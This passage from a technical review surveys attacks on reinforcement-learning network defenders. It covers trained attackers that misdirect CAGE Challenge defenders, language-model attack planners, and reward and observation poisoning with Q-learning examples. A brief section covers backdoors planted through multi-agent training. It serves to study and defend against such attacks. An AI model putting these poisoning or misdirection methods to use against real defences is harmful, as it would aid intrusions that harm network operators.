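Unfamiliar scripted attackers do not always do better than familiar ones. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited results from CAGE Challenge 4, a successor with a larger network and a team of five defending agents. KEEP, a learned defender that represents the network as a graph of connected machines, lost an average of 187 points per episode to the standard attacker. It was also tested against eight other scripted attackers, most of them aimed at particular targets, and lost more to only one of them, at 206 points. A scripted attacker's result depends on whether the script happens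 to hit a weakness, so a defender can pass many such tests and still have a serious weakness.

### Training an attacker against two strong defenders

Potteiger and colleagues searched for weaknesses by training attackers against two strong defenders for CAGE Challenge 2. CardiffUni, the competition's winner, has one policy trained against BLine, another trained against Meander, and a hand-written rule that chooses between them. The other defender was a version of KEEP. Neither BLine nor Meander ever disrupted the operational server against either defender.

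Both defenders stayed frozen while the attackers trained with PPO for 12,500 episodes of 100 steps each. An attacker could observe only the machines it had discovered, so it had to learn the defender's weaknesses from the results of its actions. Disrupting the server requires a long chain of successful actions, and the simulator's usual reward gives little sign of progress. Potteiger and colleagues therefore designed a staged reward using a behaviour tree, which is a branching plan that tracks which subtasks are complete. The attacker is rewarded for moving from the workstations to the company's servers, then to the operational server, and then for disrupting that server repeatedly.

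They tested four scenarios:

- the original attacker actions
- the original actions plus flooding, which ties up a machine's services
- the original actions with a stealthy exploit, which lowers the chance of detection from 95 to 10 percent
- both additions together

In the two scenarios with flooding, the staged reward required the attacker to flood at least three machines before moving on. Potteiger and colleagues trained each attacker four times, kept the most successful version, and ran it for 1,000 episodes. They mainly measured the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the operational server.

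| Defender | Attacker's tools | BLine and Meander | Attacker trained on the usual reward | Attacker trained on the staged reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CardiffUni | Original | 0 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| CardiffUni | With flooding | 0 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| CardiffUni | With stealthy exploit | 0 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| CardiffUni | With both | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | With flooding | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
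| KEEP | With stealthy exploit | 0 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| KEEP | With both | 0 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

CardiffUni's failure with the original tools is the clearest result. It had completely protected the server from both scripted attackers, but a trained attacker disrupted the server in about two-thirds of all steps, despite having no extra abilities and using exploits that were just as easy to detect. An attacker trained on the usual reward achieved only 0.03, so an experimenter who tested only that attacker might have concluded that CardiffUni was robust.

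Keeping the best of four attackers suits a worst-case test, since a real attacker would also use the best one available, but it means that 0.66 is not the typical result of a training run. The figures are also only approximate. If the test episodes lasted 100 steps, as in training, and the server was disrupted in 43 percent of those steps, KEEP should have lost at least 430 points, but its reported average loss in that scenario was 392. Potteiger and colleagues do not explain the difference.

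CardiffUni already had two policies, so merely adding a second did not protect it. Its rule for choosing between them is fixed, and an attacker can learn how the whole system responds, just as it would with a single frozen policy. Each policy had also trained against only one script, and the new attacker did not have to behave like either. Potteiger and colleagues do not report which policy the rule chose during the attacks, so the weakness may lie in the rule, in the policies or in both. (A mixture of policies, which draws one at random, is a different design.)

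KEEP kept the trained attacker from reaching its goal in the original scenario, but its average loss rose to 42 points, from 15 against BLine and 17 against Meander. The attacker evidently made some progress. The attacker's failure to reach its goal shows only that these training runs did not produce a successful attack.

### Exploiting the policy or using better tools

Flooding, the misdirection tool, raised the attacker's success against KEEP from 0 to 0.43. The sensors were as good as before, which suggests that KEEP wasted turns on the flooded machines.

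That is the most likely explanation for the result, but the experiment does not establish it. Potteiger and colleagues report how often the attacker succeeded but not which machines KEEP cleaned. Flooding also produces observations that were absent from KEEP's training, and KEEP may have responded badly to them without favouring the flooded machines. A record of KEEP's actions before and after each flood would help settle the question.

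The stealthy exploit, the evasion tool, removed most of the alerts on which KEEP relied and raised the attacker's success to 0.71. The attacker had a much better tool, so the result cannot all be due to a fault in the policy. The results for the scripted attackers, BLine and Meander, do not show how much is due to the policy, because these attackers never used the new tools. KEEP's losses to them are identical in all four scenarios. A fairer comparison would have given them the stealthy exploit as well.

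Giving the trained attackers flooding lowered their success against CardiffUni from 0.66 to 0.61, and adding it to the stealthy exploit lowered their success against KEEP from 0.71 to 0.63. The reward probably explains both drops, since it made the attackers spend turns on flooding whether or not they needed a diversion. An attacker can always ignore an extra tool, so its best possible result should never get worse, and at least some of the figures in the table therefore understate what an attacker with those tools could do.

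The simulator's faults may also have helped the attackers. Besides the missed exploits mentioned earlier, *CybORG++* reports that several of the defender's actions do not work as intended. An attacker that learns by trial and error will tend to find and use such gaps. KEEP's result with the original tools suggests that the network could be defended despite these faults, but they could account for part of CardiffUni's failure.

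### Retraining KEEP

Potteiger and colleagues then unfroze KEEP and trained it further in each scenario, against the new attacker as well as BLine and Meander. They left CardiffUni out because its hand-written rule did not fit their training method.

| Scenario | KEEP's loss before retraining | KEEP's loss after retraining | Attacker success before | Attacker success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
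| Original | 42.1 | 35.9 | 0 | 0 |
| With flooding | 392.4 | 21.3 | 0.43 | 0 |
| With stealthy exploit | 757.5 | 55.2 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| With both | 894.1 | 39.7 | 0.63 | 0 |

After retraining, KEEP's loss to the stealthy attacker fell by 93 percent, although the exploit was as hard to detect as before. A better policy could therefore have avoided most of the earlier damage with the sensors KEEP already had. Retraining made KEEP only a little worse against the old attackers. Its loss to BLine rose from 15 points to between 18 and 25, depending on the scenario, and its loss to Meander rose from 17 to between 19 and 22.

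These results show that KEEP learned to stop one particular attacker in each scenario. Potteiger and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the retrained defender, so its worst case remains unknown. The two-path game shows how the improvement could be misleading. If a defender that always inspects path B were retrained only against an attacker who uses path A, it would learn to inspect A every time, and its loss against that attacker would fall from 10 to 0. The next attacker could then use path B and cause a loss of 4.

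KEEP also continued to train against BLine and Meander, which makes such a complete switch less likely. But it stopped both of those attackers easily, and neither used the new tools. A second round of attacker training would show whether KEEP had learned a general response to flooding and stealth or had only adapted to one attacker.

### A learned diversion

*The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's thesis from the University of Edinburgh, describes in more detail how a trained attacker can mislead a defender. Meijer trained a PPO defender for four million steps against both scripted attackers in CAGE Challenge 2, then froze it and trained a black-box attacker against it. The attacker could influence the defender's observations only through the usual attack actions.

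Learning from scratch to attack a competent defender was too difficult, so the attacker first practised for 600,000 steps against a defender that only monitored the network, until it could reliably reach the operational server. It then trained for two million steps against the frozen competent defender. The table gives the results of 1,000 test episodes of 100 steps each.

| Attacker | Defender's score | Episodes in which the attacker gained full access to the operational server | Episodes in which the defender prevented any disruption |
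| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0% | 100% |
| BLine | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

In almost every episode, the trained attacker gained full access to the server the defender was supposed to protect. The defender often restored the server just in time to prevent disruption, so it still succeeded in 59.4 percent of episodes. When Meijer extended the episodes to 150 steps, that figure fell to 49.4 percent. A real intruder has no time limit, so even the lower figure may be too favourable to the defender.

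Meijer examined individual episodes to see how the attacker got through. When an attacker gained full control of a workstation, the defender usually restored that workstation or set up a decoy on one of the company's servers. The trained attacker exploited this response. After gaining access to a server, it took full control of a workstation again, which drew the defender back to the user subnet. The defender used its next action there instead of on the server, giving the attacker another step to advance.

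Meijer calls this an evasion attack, but under the definitions used here it is misdirection. The alert from the workstation was genuine and the sensors reported it correctly, but the defender responded to that intrusion while a more serious one continued. It might have avoided this by prioritising the server, if it had enough information to recognise the danger there.

The trained attacker also varied its route. The scripted attackers reach the operational server from the machine where they find its address, but the trained one learned that it could use the address from any server it controlled, so the defender faced an attack from several directions. RandomMeander's success in *Beyond CAGE* suggests a related gap in the defenders' training, because that attacker also returned to machines that the defenders had not learned to expect it to revisit.

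The evidence for deliberate-looking diversions comes from examples, though, and some of the attacker's odd behaviour was probably poor play. About 7 percent of its actions were invalid. Meijer found it hard to tell during training whether apparently pointless actions helped mislead the defender or showed that the attacker was still learning. To measure how much the diversion contributed, an experimenter could stop the attacker from returning to workstations and see how far its success fell.

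An earlier version of the attacker had misdirected the defender in a different way. It repeatedly took over the same machine, and the defender restored the machine each time, so the attacker in effect used the defence to deny service to that machine's users. Meijer wanted an attacker that would reach the operational server, and changed the reward to discourage this loop. The loop could still have served an intruder whose aim was disruption.

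The defender was average, and Meijer estimates that it would have ranked around 12th in the original competition. Meijer raised the penalty for Restore from 1 point to 5 during training to stop the defender from constantly restoring machines. This may have made it slower to use the only action that removes an intruder with full control. Meijer did not test the attacker against the competition's winners or try any countermeasure.

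Even against this weaker defender, the attacker did much less damage than the best attackers in Potteiger and colleagues' study. The defender loses 10 points for each disruption, so an average loss of 119 means at most 12 disruptions per episode. The attacker trained on the staged reward disrupted the server in about 66 of every 100 steps against CardiffUni. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the comparison is another reason to treat a trained attacker's result as a lower bound on the possible damage.

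Meijer's threat model assumes that customers could buy a trained defender as a finished product, and that the attacker can query it without knowing its parameters. Training the attacker took about 20,000 episodes against the frozen defender, and attempting that on the victim's own network would be very risky.

### Larger networks and stronger baselines

In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test in two newer simulators. For each frozen defender, they trained a separate attacker based on a language model. The model plans a complete attack, and a second model turns the plan into a program that runs for a whole episode. The results of earlier attacks provide the reward. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary PPO attacker against each defender.

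The defender in the CyberWheel simulator is a true single-policy controller. It is trained with PPO, and its reward depends largely on luring the attacker into decoys. Its average reward was 4,575 against the standard scripted attacker but only 36 against the language-model attacker, which had learned to give up on machines where its attacks kept failing and so was better able to avoid the decoys. The PPO attacker did slightly better, reducing the defender's reward to −66, so an elaborate attacker was not needed against this defender.

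The four defenders in CAGE Challenge 4 are teams of agents, so they are not strictly single-policy controllers, but their policies were also frozen. The last column of the table shows a separate test, for which Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker by hand instead of training one.

| Defender | Standard script | PPO attacker | Language-model attacker | Hand-written attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
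| Graph-based defender of the same type as KEEP | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | −1,116 (KEEP) |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 | −843 |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | Not tested |
| Team of separate PPO agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | Not tested |

Masukawa and colleagues report that the language-model attacker made the four scores worse by an average of 628 percent, compared with 36 percent for the PPO attacker. Against the second version of H-MARL, the PPO attacker did only a third as much damage as the standard script, so its training missed attacks that were available.

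Rice and colleagues show why a large fall in score does not prove that an attacker has exploited a policy. Their hand-written attacker has the same actions as the standard one, but it gains full control of machines faster, returns more often to those it already controls, and spends more of its time on the two actions that directly lower the defender's score. Rice and colleagues did not tune it to any defender by training or automated search, yet KEEP and H-MARL Expert each lost about six times as many points against it as against the standard attacker.

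Against H-MARL Expert, the hand-written attacker did 843 points of damage, and the language-model attacker trained against that defender did 850. Most of the fall in the defender's score could therefore be due to the weakness of the standard attacker. Against a defender of KEEP's type, the language-model attacker did nearly twice as much damage as the hand-written one, which suggests that it learned to exploit a more specific weakness. That comparison is less exact because the two studies may not have used the same trained copy of the defender.

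Neither study estimates the smallest loss a defender could achieve against these stronger attackers, so it is unknown how much of the damage was avoidable. Potteiger and colleagues' retraining experiment, by contrast, shows that another policy could have prevented most of the loss to the same attacker.

Random variation is too small to explain sixfold losses, but it could easily produce some of the smaller reported differences. Rice and colleagues ran the same KEEP policy several times on the same 100 simulated episodes, changing only the random draws that determine its actions. The average scores differed by up to 15 points, whereas the gap between first and second place on the competition's leaderboard was less than 5.

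Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in KEEP's released training program and used it to train three new copies. The copies differed only in their random starting conditions and training episodes, but against the standard attacker they lost 190, 219 and 317 points on average. A company that trains its own copy might therefore get a noticeably different policy from the public one. An attacker who had practised against the public copy might do worse against the company's, but these experiments do not test that. Meijer lists a similar test, on the competition's winning defenders, as future work.

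## Experiments that corrupt a controller while it learns

Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP in a simulator, where they controlled the attacker and the simulator supplied the correct reward at every step. A defence that keeps learning on a working network has neither advantage. It learns from live traffic, including the attacker's, so the attacker can influence the policy itself as well as its observations. A corrupted policy may keep making mistakes after the attacker stops interfering.

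### How one false signal changes a policy

Suppose a sensor raises an alarm on a workstation, and the defender can either isolate the machine or wait. Its current estimates are Q(isolate) = 4 and Q(wait) = 3.5. It isolates the machine, receives a reward of 2, and reaches a state in which the best action has an estimated value of 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, which moves the estimate halfway to its new target, the Q-learning update is

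Q(isolate) ← 4 + 0.5 × (2 + 0.9 × 3 − 4) = 4.35

An attacker could flip the sign of the reward, or make the next state look like one in which the intruder has spread and the best action is worth only −2.

| What the learner receives | Reward | Best value in next state | Target | New Q(isolate) | Action that now looks best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True signals | 2 | 3 | 4.7 | 4.35 | Isolate |
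| Flipped reward | −2 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.35 | Wait |
| False next state | 2 | −2 | 0.2 | 2.10 | Wait |

After the flipped reward, one update with the correct reward would raise Q(isolate) to 3.525, just enough to make isolation the better choice again. But waiting now has the higher Q-value, so the defender will get that update only when it tries isolation while exploring.

Occasional interference has a limited effect because a learner averages over many updates. If the attacker flips a random fraction q of the rewards for isolating, and the other values stay the same, Q(isolate) settles at around 4.7 − 4q. It stays below 3.5 only if q is more than 30 percent.

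Deep Q-networks also store past steps in a replay buffer and train on samples from it, so they can learn from the same false record many times. (*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, a 2026 paper on supervised detectors, raises the same concern about replay buffers.)

### An early test in a software-defined network

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, tested attacks on a defender while it learned to protect an emulated network of 32 machines and 48 links. An intruder started on three machines and spread towards a critical server. At each step, the defender could isolate and patch a machine, reconnect one, move the server, or do nothing. It observed one bit for each machine (clean or compromised) and one for each link (on or off), 80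 in total. The detection system caught 90 percent of compromises and raised no false alarms before the attacker interfered with it.

Han and colleagues trained two defenders. One was a double deep Q-network, a variant of the deep Q-network that overestimates values less, and the other used A3C, an actor-critic method that runs several learners in parallel. Without interference, both learned to save the server by isolating four machines. The double deep Q-network kept 21 machines clean and connected to the server, and A3C kept 20.

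In one experiment, an attacker with access to the deep Q-network's training process flipped the signs of up to 5 percent of the rewards, choosing the ones that would most increase the network's training error. The defender took longer to learn, sometimes much longer, but still found the best actions. That fits the example above, where flipping 5 percent of the rewards at random lowers Q(isolate) only from 4.7 to 4.5. Increasing the training error was also the wrong goal for the attacker, since a large error doesn't necessarily change which action looks best.

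Falsified states did far more damage. At every step, the attacker made one clean machine look compromised and one compromised machine look clean, choosing the pair that most reduced the apparent value of the defender's preferred next action. The average number of machines saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for the deep Q-network and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C.

The attacker could falsify the state at every step but only 5 percent of the rewards, so these results don't show that false states are inherently more dangerous than false rewards. A fair comparison would let the attacker falsify states and rewards equally often.

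### Weaker attackers

An attacker is unlikely to control the reported state of every machine, so Han and colleagues limited the false alarms to two machines and the missed detections to another two. The attack became less effective, but the defenders still saved fewer than half as many machines as they did without interference. The machines that the attacker could hide were all among the three it held from the start. Hiding them is fairly plausible, because malware can sometimes suppress alerts on a machine it controls. Raising a false alarm on a clean machine might take only some suspicious traffic, but the attacker would have to time it correctly.

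Black-box attackers, who used a surrogate to choose the false readings, did only slightly worse than white-box attackers, even when the surrogate used a different learning algorithm from the target. However, Han and colleagues had picked the permitted machines by running unrestricted white-box attacks. If the black-box attackers used the same lists, they benefited from knowledge an outsider would not have.

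In further tests, an attacker who knew the best sequence of actions and tried to stop the defender from learning it did more damage than one who worked only from the defender's current preferences. Trying to teach the defender a specific wrong action was less effective. Attacks limited to the first three steps of each training episode were weaker but still worked.

It is unclear how much of the damage came from the defender learning a worse policy. The false readings entered its observations during training, so they could distort its immediate choice of action as well as its later ones. Han and colleagues do not report testing the trained policy against the intruder with accurate readings, after the attacker stops interfering. The results therefore combine the effects of poisoning with those of ordinary deception.

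Han and colleagues also tried a remedy they call adversarial training. Whenever the deep Q-network deliberately chose an action and received a positive reward, they increased the reward by 5 percent, up to a maximum of 1, to encourage good actions that the attacker was trying to discredit. This made the defender much less vulnerable to the white-box attack with limited machines, but they describe the results as preliminary and give them only in a chart.

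It is not obvious why such a small bonus helps so much. In the example above, a 5 percent bonus would raise the target by 0.1, while the false state lowers it by 4.5. The attacker also didn't know about the bonus, so didn't try to overcome it.

### A larger network and a less informed attacker

In a follow-up a year later, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) used an emulated network of 100 machines and 172 links. The defender observed the whole network, while the attacker could map only 34 machines in one version and 51 in the other. Without interference, the best policy saved 92 machines in the first version and 82 in the second.

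The attacker trained a surrogate defender on the visible part of the network. The attacker could hide two compromised machines and raise false alarms on a list of four, six or eight clean ones. These attacks often made the defender lose the critical server or additional machines. They generally did more damage when the attacker could map more of the network, probably because the surrogate then resembled the real defender more closely.

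With six machines available for false alarms, the attacker did more damage by falsifying one reading of each kind per step than by falsifying two of each. Han and colleagues explain that the attacker used up the available machines more slowly and so corrupted more steps of each episode.

In the strongest attack, with eight machines available and two false readings of each kind per step, the defender lost the critical server in almost every run. The 2018 remedy did not work well on this network, so Han and colleagues proposed another, which they call inversion. It reverses the attacker's method of making the defender's preferred action look bad. For each observation, the defender looks for changes to the machines' reported states that would make that action look as good as possible, then trains on the corrected version.

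With inversion, the defender lost the critical server in less than 30 percent of runs on average, down from almost 100 percent. Inversion helped even when the defender misjudged the number of false readings. When there was no attack, the defender usually learned the best policy, though the deep Q-network sometimes saved one machine fewer. But the search covers all 100 machines at each step, which slows training considerably.

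The method also has a weakness that these tests do not measure. The defender works out its preferred action from the falsified observation, so if the attack has already changed that preference, inversion will reinforce the wrong choice. More generally, the defender corrects its data to agree with its existing plan. If an intruder behaves in a new way, accurate readings may make the plan look bad, and inversion could then remove the evidence the defender needs. An attacker who knew about the method could try to exploit this.

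Both studies report early results. Their intruder follows a script and must take over every machine on its route, and there is no background traffic to cause false alarms. The 2018 experiments ran only 15 to 25 times each.

Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2023) later got mixed results with a version of the same state-falsification attack. Their paper, *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks*, tested it in a 32-machine network where the intruder also learned. One defender was a double deep Q-network. The other, N2D, first relies on a memory of successful actions and then switches to a deep Q-network. The defenders played ten games at each of three maximum lengths.

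| Defender | Maximum turns | Wins without poisoning | Wins with poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N2D | 50,000 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| N2D | 500,000 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Double deep Q-network | 50,000 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Double deep Q-network | 500,000 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Ten games are too few to show whether N2D resists the attack. The table leaves out the 5,000-turn games because their published results appear to contain a copying error. Under attack, both defenders have the same ten game lengths in the same order.

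### When an attacker can choose the policy

An attacker may want the defender to learn a particular policy, such as leaving a certain server alone. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, worked out when an attacker can achieve this against Q-learning with a finite number of states and actions. Their learner minimises costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

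Let π† be the policy the attacker wants and c̃(s, a) the falsified cost of action a in state s. Let V†(s) be the total discounted cost, according to the falsified signals, of following π† from state s. In the notation used here, the learner ends up with π† if and only if

c̃(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V†(s′) > V†(s)

for every state s and every action a that π† would not choose there. The left side is the apparent cost of departing from π† for one step and then returning to it. The attacker therefore has to make every departure look more costly than obeying. If the attacker can set every cost freely, this is always possible. They can assign any costs to the actions in π† and then make all the other actions expensive enough.

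An attacker who can change the costs only slightly may fail. Huang and Zhu prove that falsifying the costs by at most d changes the learned Q-values by at most d/(1 − γ). If reaching π† requires a change of at least D in some Q-value, the attacker must falsify at least one cost by (1 − γ)D or more.

In the paper's example, a reservoir controller opens or shuts a valve at three water levels, with γ = 0.8. The attacker wants the valve to stay shut at the highest level, so that the reservoir overflows. The true cost of keeping it shut there is 30, D is 17.66, and the formula guarantees safety against changes smaller than 3.53. Solving the example exactly gives a real threshold of 17.66 if the attacker can change every cost, and about 35.3 if they can change only the cost of keeping the valve shut at the highest level. The guarantee is correct but greatly understates how much interference this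 learner can withstand.

Limiting the attacker to certain states does not always protect the controller. In the same example, an attacker who can falsify costs only at the highest water level can still make the controller open the valve at the lowest, whatever the true costs are at other levels. The attacker makes the highest level look disastrous, and the controller drains the reservoir to avoid it. Similarly, if an attacker made the loss of one machine look extremely costly, a network defender might learn to neglect other machines to protect that one.

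The theory assumes that the falsified cost is always the same for a given state and action. Huang and Zhu call such attacks "stealthy", although consistency alone would not hide an implausible cost. Under this assumption, Q-learning with a table of values converges to a predictable result, but deep Q-networks have no such guarantee. Huang and Zhu's most capable attacker knows the probability of every transition, which an outsider would have to estimate.

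Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study when an attacker can corrupt learning with little falsification of rewards. Their attacker leaves the reward alone when the learner follows the policy the attacker wants and falsifies it otherwise. If the learner soon adopts that policy, the attacker rarely has to intervene again, so the total falsification grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

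This is not always possible in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards depend on a shared set of features. Changing the reward for one action can also change the apparent rewards of others, and there may be no consistent set of false rewards that makes the attacker's policy look best. The attacker then has to keep intervening at a steady rate. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their criterion on three simulated control tasks. Attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of the cases it classed as vulnerable and failed in 88 to 95 percent of those it classed as robust. Nobody appears to have applied it to a network defender, so it is unknown whether a typical one would be classed as vulnerable or robust.

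### Few recent experiments

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have poisoned an RL network defender, even though researchers have begun to train defenders outside simulators. Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, trained a defender for three days on eight parallel copies of an eight-machine network with real software and scripted users. It lost about half as many points as two deep Q-network variants trained for the same time. Their threat model explicitly excludes policy poisoning and attackers that adapt to the defender.

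Their method learns a model of the network and then trains the policy mostly on imagined episodes, so false data could distort the model and, through it, many of those episodes. The training set is also small, because each episode lasts about eight minutes and the eight copies can run at most about 4,100 episodes in three days. The reward penalises successful compromises, which the testbed can identify but the defender cannot observe. On a real network, someone would have to estimate that reward, probably from alerts, and an attacker who falsified the alerts could then corrupt both the observation and the reward.

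The closest recent experiments concern wireless networks. *When Critics Disagree* (2026) describes an attack that slightly lowers a controller's rewards when its two value networks disagree, and *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) studies one that flips or shrinks rewards when the controller is doing well. In *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attacked controllers that share what they learn and switch off mobile-network cells to save energy. Their two attacks corrupted the shared models and reduced network performance by 34 and 77 percent.

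All of these attackers need access to the training process, but *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can sometimes do without it. Developers often train a policy alongside agents supplied by other people. A malicious agent can use ordinary, permitted actions to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that the attacker can trigger later. By corrupting 3 percent of the training data, the attack achieved a peak success rate above 90 percent and cut the victim's returns by 80 percent. A company that trained its defender against a downloaded attack program might take a similar risk, although the paper's abstract does not mention network defence.

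### Freezing the policy or letting it learn

A frozen policy is safe from further poisoning, but attackers can study it for as long as they like, and it keeps any backdoor planted during training. If Meijer's defender had kept changing, some of the attacker's practice against it would have been wasted.

An attacker can still study a defender that keeps learning, because its learning rule stays the same. In game-theoretic terms, such a defender is a single policy with a very large memory, which contains its current parameters. An attacker who knows the learning rule could in principle plan how each episode will change those parameters, but this is much harder than finding a best response to a frozen policy.

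The attacker can also teach the defender the wrong lesson without falsifying anything. In the earlier two-path game, suppose the attacker uses path B until the defender learns to inspect B every time. The attacker continues on B for n more episodes, all of which the defender stops, and then switches to A. The defender loses 10 points per episode for the m episodes it takes to adapt. Its average loss from the time it first learned to inspect B is

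10m / (n + m)

A frozen equilibrium policy loses 2.86 per episode whatever the attacker does, so the learning defender does worse if m is more than 40 percent of n. A learning defender that adapts quickly does better on average. But the average doesn't matter to a thief who needs only one undefended episode to copy a database. Faster learning also reduces the number of episodes the attacker needs to teach the defender to ignore path A.

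Retraining in a simulator, as Potteiger and colleagues did with KEEP, lets a defender adapt without learning from live traffic, so an intruder on the network cannot corrupt the training data. But the developers must know which new tools attackers are using, and the simulator must resemble the real network. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early CybORG test in which policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66 percent of the time in the matching emulator.

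Defenders that learn from live data can also check what they learn before using it. Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments*, apply this idea to roadside stations that use deep Q-networks to detect false messages from vehicles. Each station tests other stations' policies on its own traffic and accepts data only from stations whose policies score above a threshold. However, the method rescales the scores so that the best policy always gets 1, so at least one station passes even if an attacker has corrupted them all. A network defender could instead compare each updated policy with the frozen one already in service. This would catch a general decline in performance, but not a backdoor whose trigger was missing from the test.

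## Evidence from RL controllers outside security

Researchers have also attacked learned policies in games, driving simulators, internet transport and road traffic. Many of these attackers, like a network intruder, can influence a policy only through the environment it observes. In some of the experiments, a new attacker trains against a policy that has already adapted to an earlier attacker, a test that Potteiger and colleagues left out.

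### Winning by falling over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked policies that control simulated robots in two-player contests. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which a policy trains against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and used PPO to train a new opponent, an approximate best response to that victim, for only 20 million steps. This adversary could only move its own body, whose position the victim observed. It couldn't read the victim's parameters or directly edit its observations.

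In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47 percent of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86 percent. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1 percent of games. To test whether the adversary's posture was confusing the runner, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker by replacing its position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position.

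| Runner | Games won by the normal blocker | Games won by the adversarial blocker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observes the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded to the blocker | 78% | 1% |

A runner that could not observe the blocker did worse against the normal blocker but was nearly unbeatable against the adversarial one. No policy in the game is best against all the others, and *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. As in the two-path game, randomising would improve the worst case. If the runner secretly decided before each game whether to observe the blocker, and observed it in 66 percent of games, it would lose about 57 percent of games to either blocker. A new adversary trained against that mixture might still beat it more often.

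The blinded runner can reach the line without watching its opponent, but a network defender that ignores the attacker has nothing to respond to. The defender could instead ignore some of the measurements that attackers control most easily. The attack did much worse in a wrestling game between four-legged robots, where the adversary controlled 15 of the victim's inputs, than in one between humanoids, where it controlled 24. This is only weak evidence that ignoring some measurements would help, because four-legged robots are also harder to knock over.

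The adversary had advantages that an intruder lacks. It could fail without losing anything, and it could adjust every joint at every step, while an attacker in CAGE Challenge 2 chooses from a short list of actions.

These attacks may be detectable from the activity of the policy's neural network. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the victim network's activity during normal games, and the activity the adversary caused was the least likely of all under that model. In humanoid wrestling, however, some normal opponents that the model had not been fitted to looked as unusual as one moving at random. A network alarm based on this measure could therefore go off when legitimate users change their habits.

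### A new attacker after retraining

Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new blocker lay down and tripped the runner, so retraining had apparently fixed the runner's confusion but left another weakness. Retraining also made the runner worse against the normal blocker. A runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer beat the normal blocker, and one retrained against both lost 57 percent of games to it, up from 48 percent.

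Later work on Go gave similar results with much stronger victims. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo, a program far better than any human. The adversaries don't play Go well, but they win by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The same strategy worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could use it without a computer's help.

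Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them:

- KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary then stopped winning, but more training brought its win rate back up to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the computing power that the defence had needed.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a version that usually beat the earlier adversaries. A newly trained one won 81 percent of games against it, with less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute, although it did worse when the program searched further ahead.
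- A different neural network design had the same weakness.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, which a novice can learn to counter.

KEEP's retraining against one attacker in each scenario is therefore unlikely to have made it robust in general. But an intruder would find such an attack harder to develop. The Go adversaries could query the victim's neural network on any position, and one of them needed about 500 days of GPU time to win 60 percent of its games. A mistake also matters more in Go, where one blunder can decide the game, than in network defence, where a defender that notices its mistake in time can still rebuild the machine.

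### Interference from bystanders

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers that take no direct part in the victim's task. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the bystanders were extra units that did not directly harm the victim's army. In a driving simulator, they were other cars on the road. The attacker didn't know the victims' parameters or rewards, and its only feedback was how each episode ended. A second neural network used the bystanders' partial observations to estimate how much each step had contributed to that result.

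On four StarCraft maps, the victims' win rates fell from 95–100 percent to 0–10 percent. Their success rates fell from 100 to 12 percent on a simulated highway and from 72 to 28 percent at an intersection. Some of this drop may be due to obstruction rather than misdirection, since the reward encouraged the bystanders to delay the victims, and a car can do that by blocking a lane. Peng and colleagues did not repeat the tests with the bystanders hidden from the victims, which would have helped separate the two effects.

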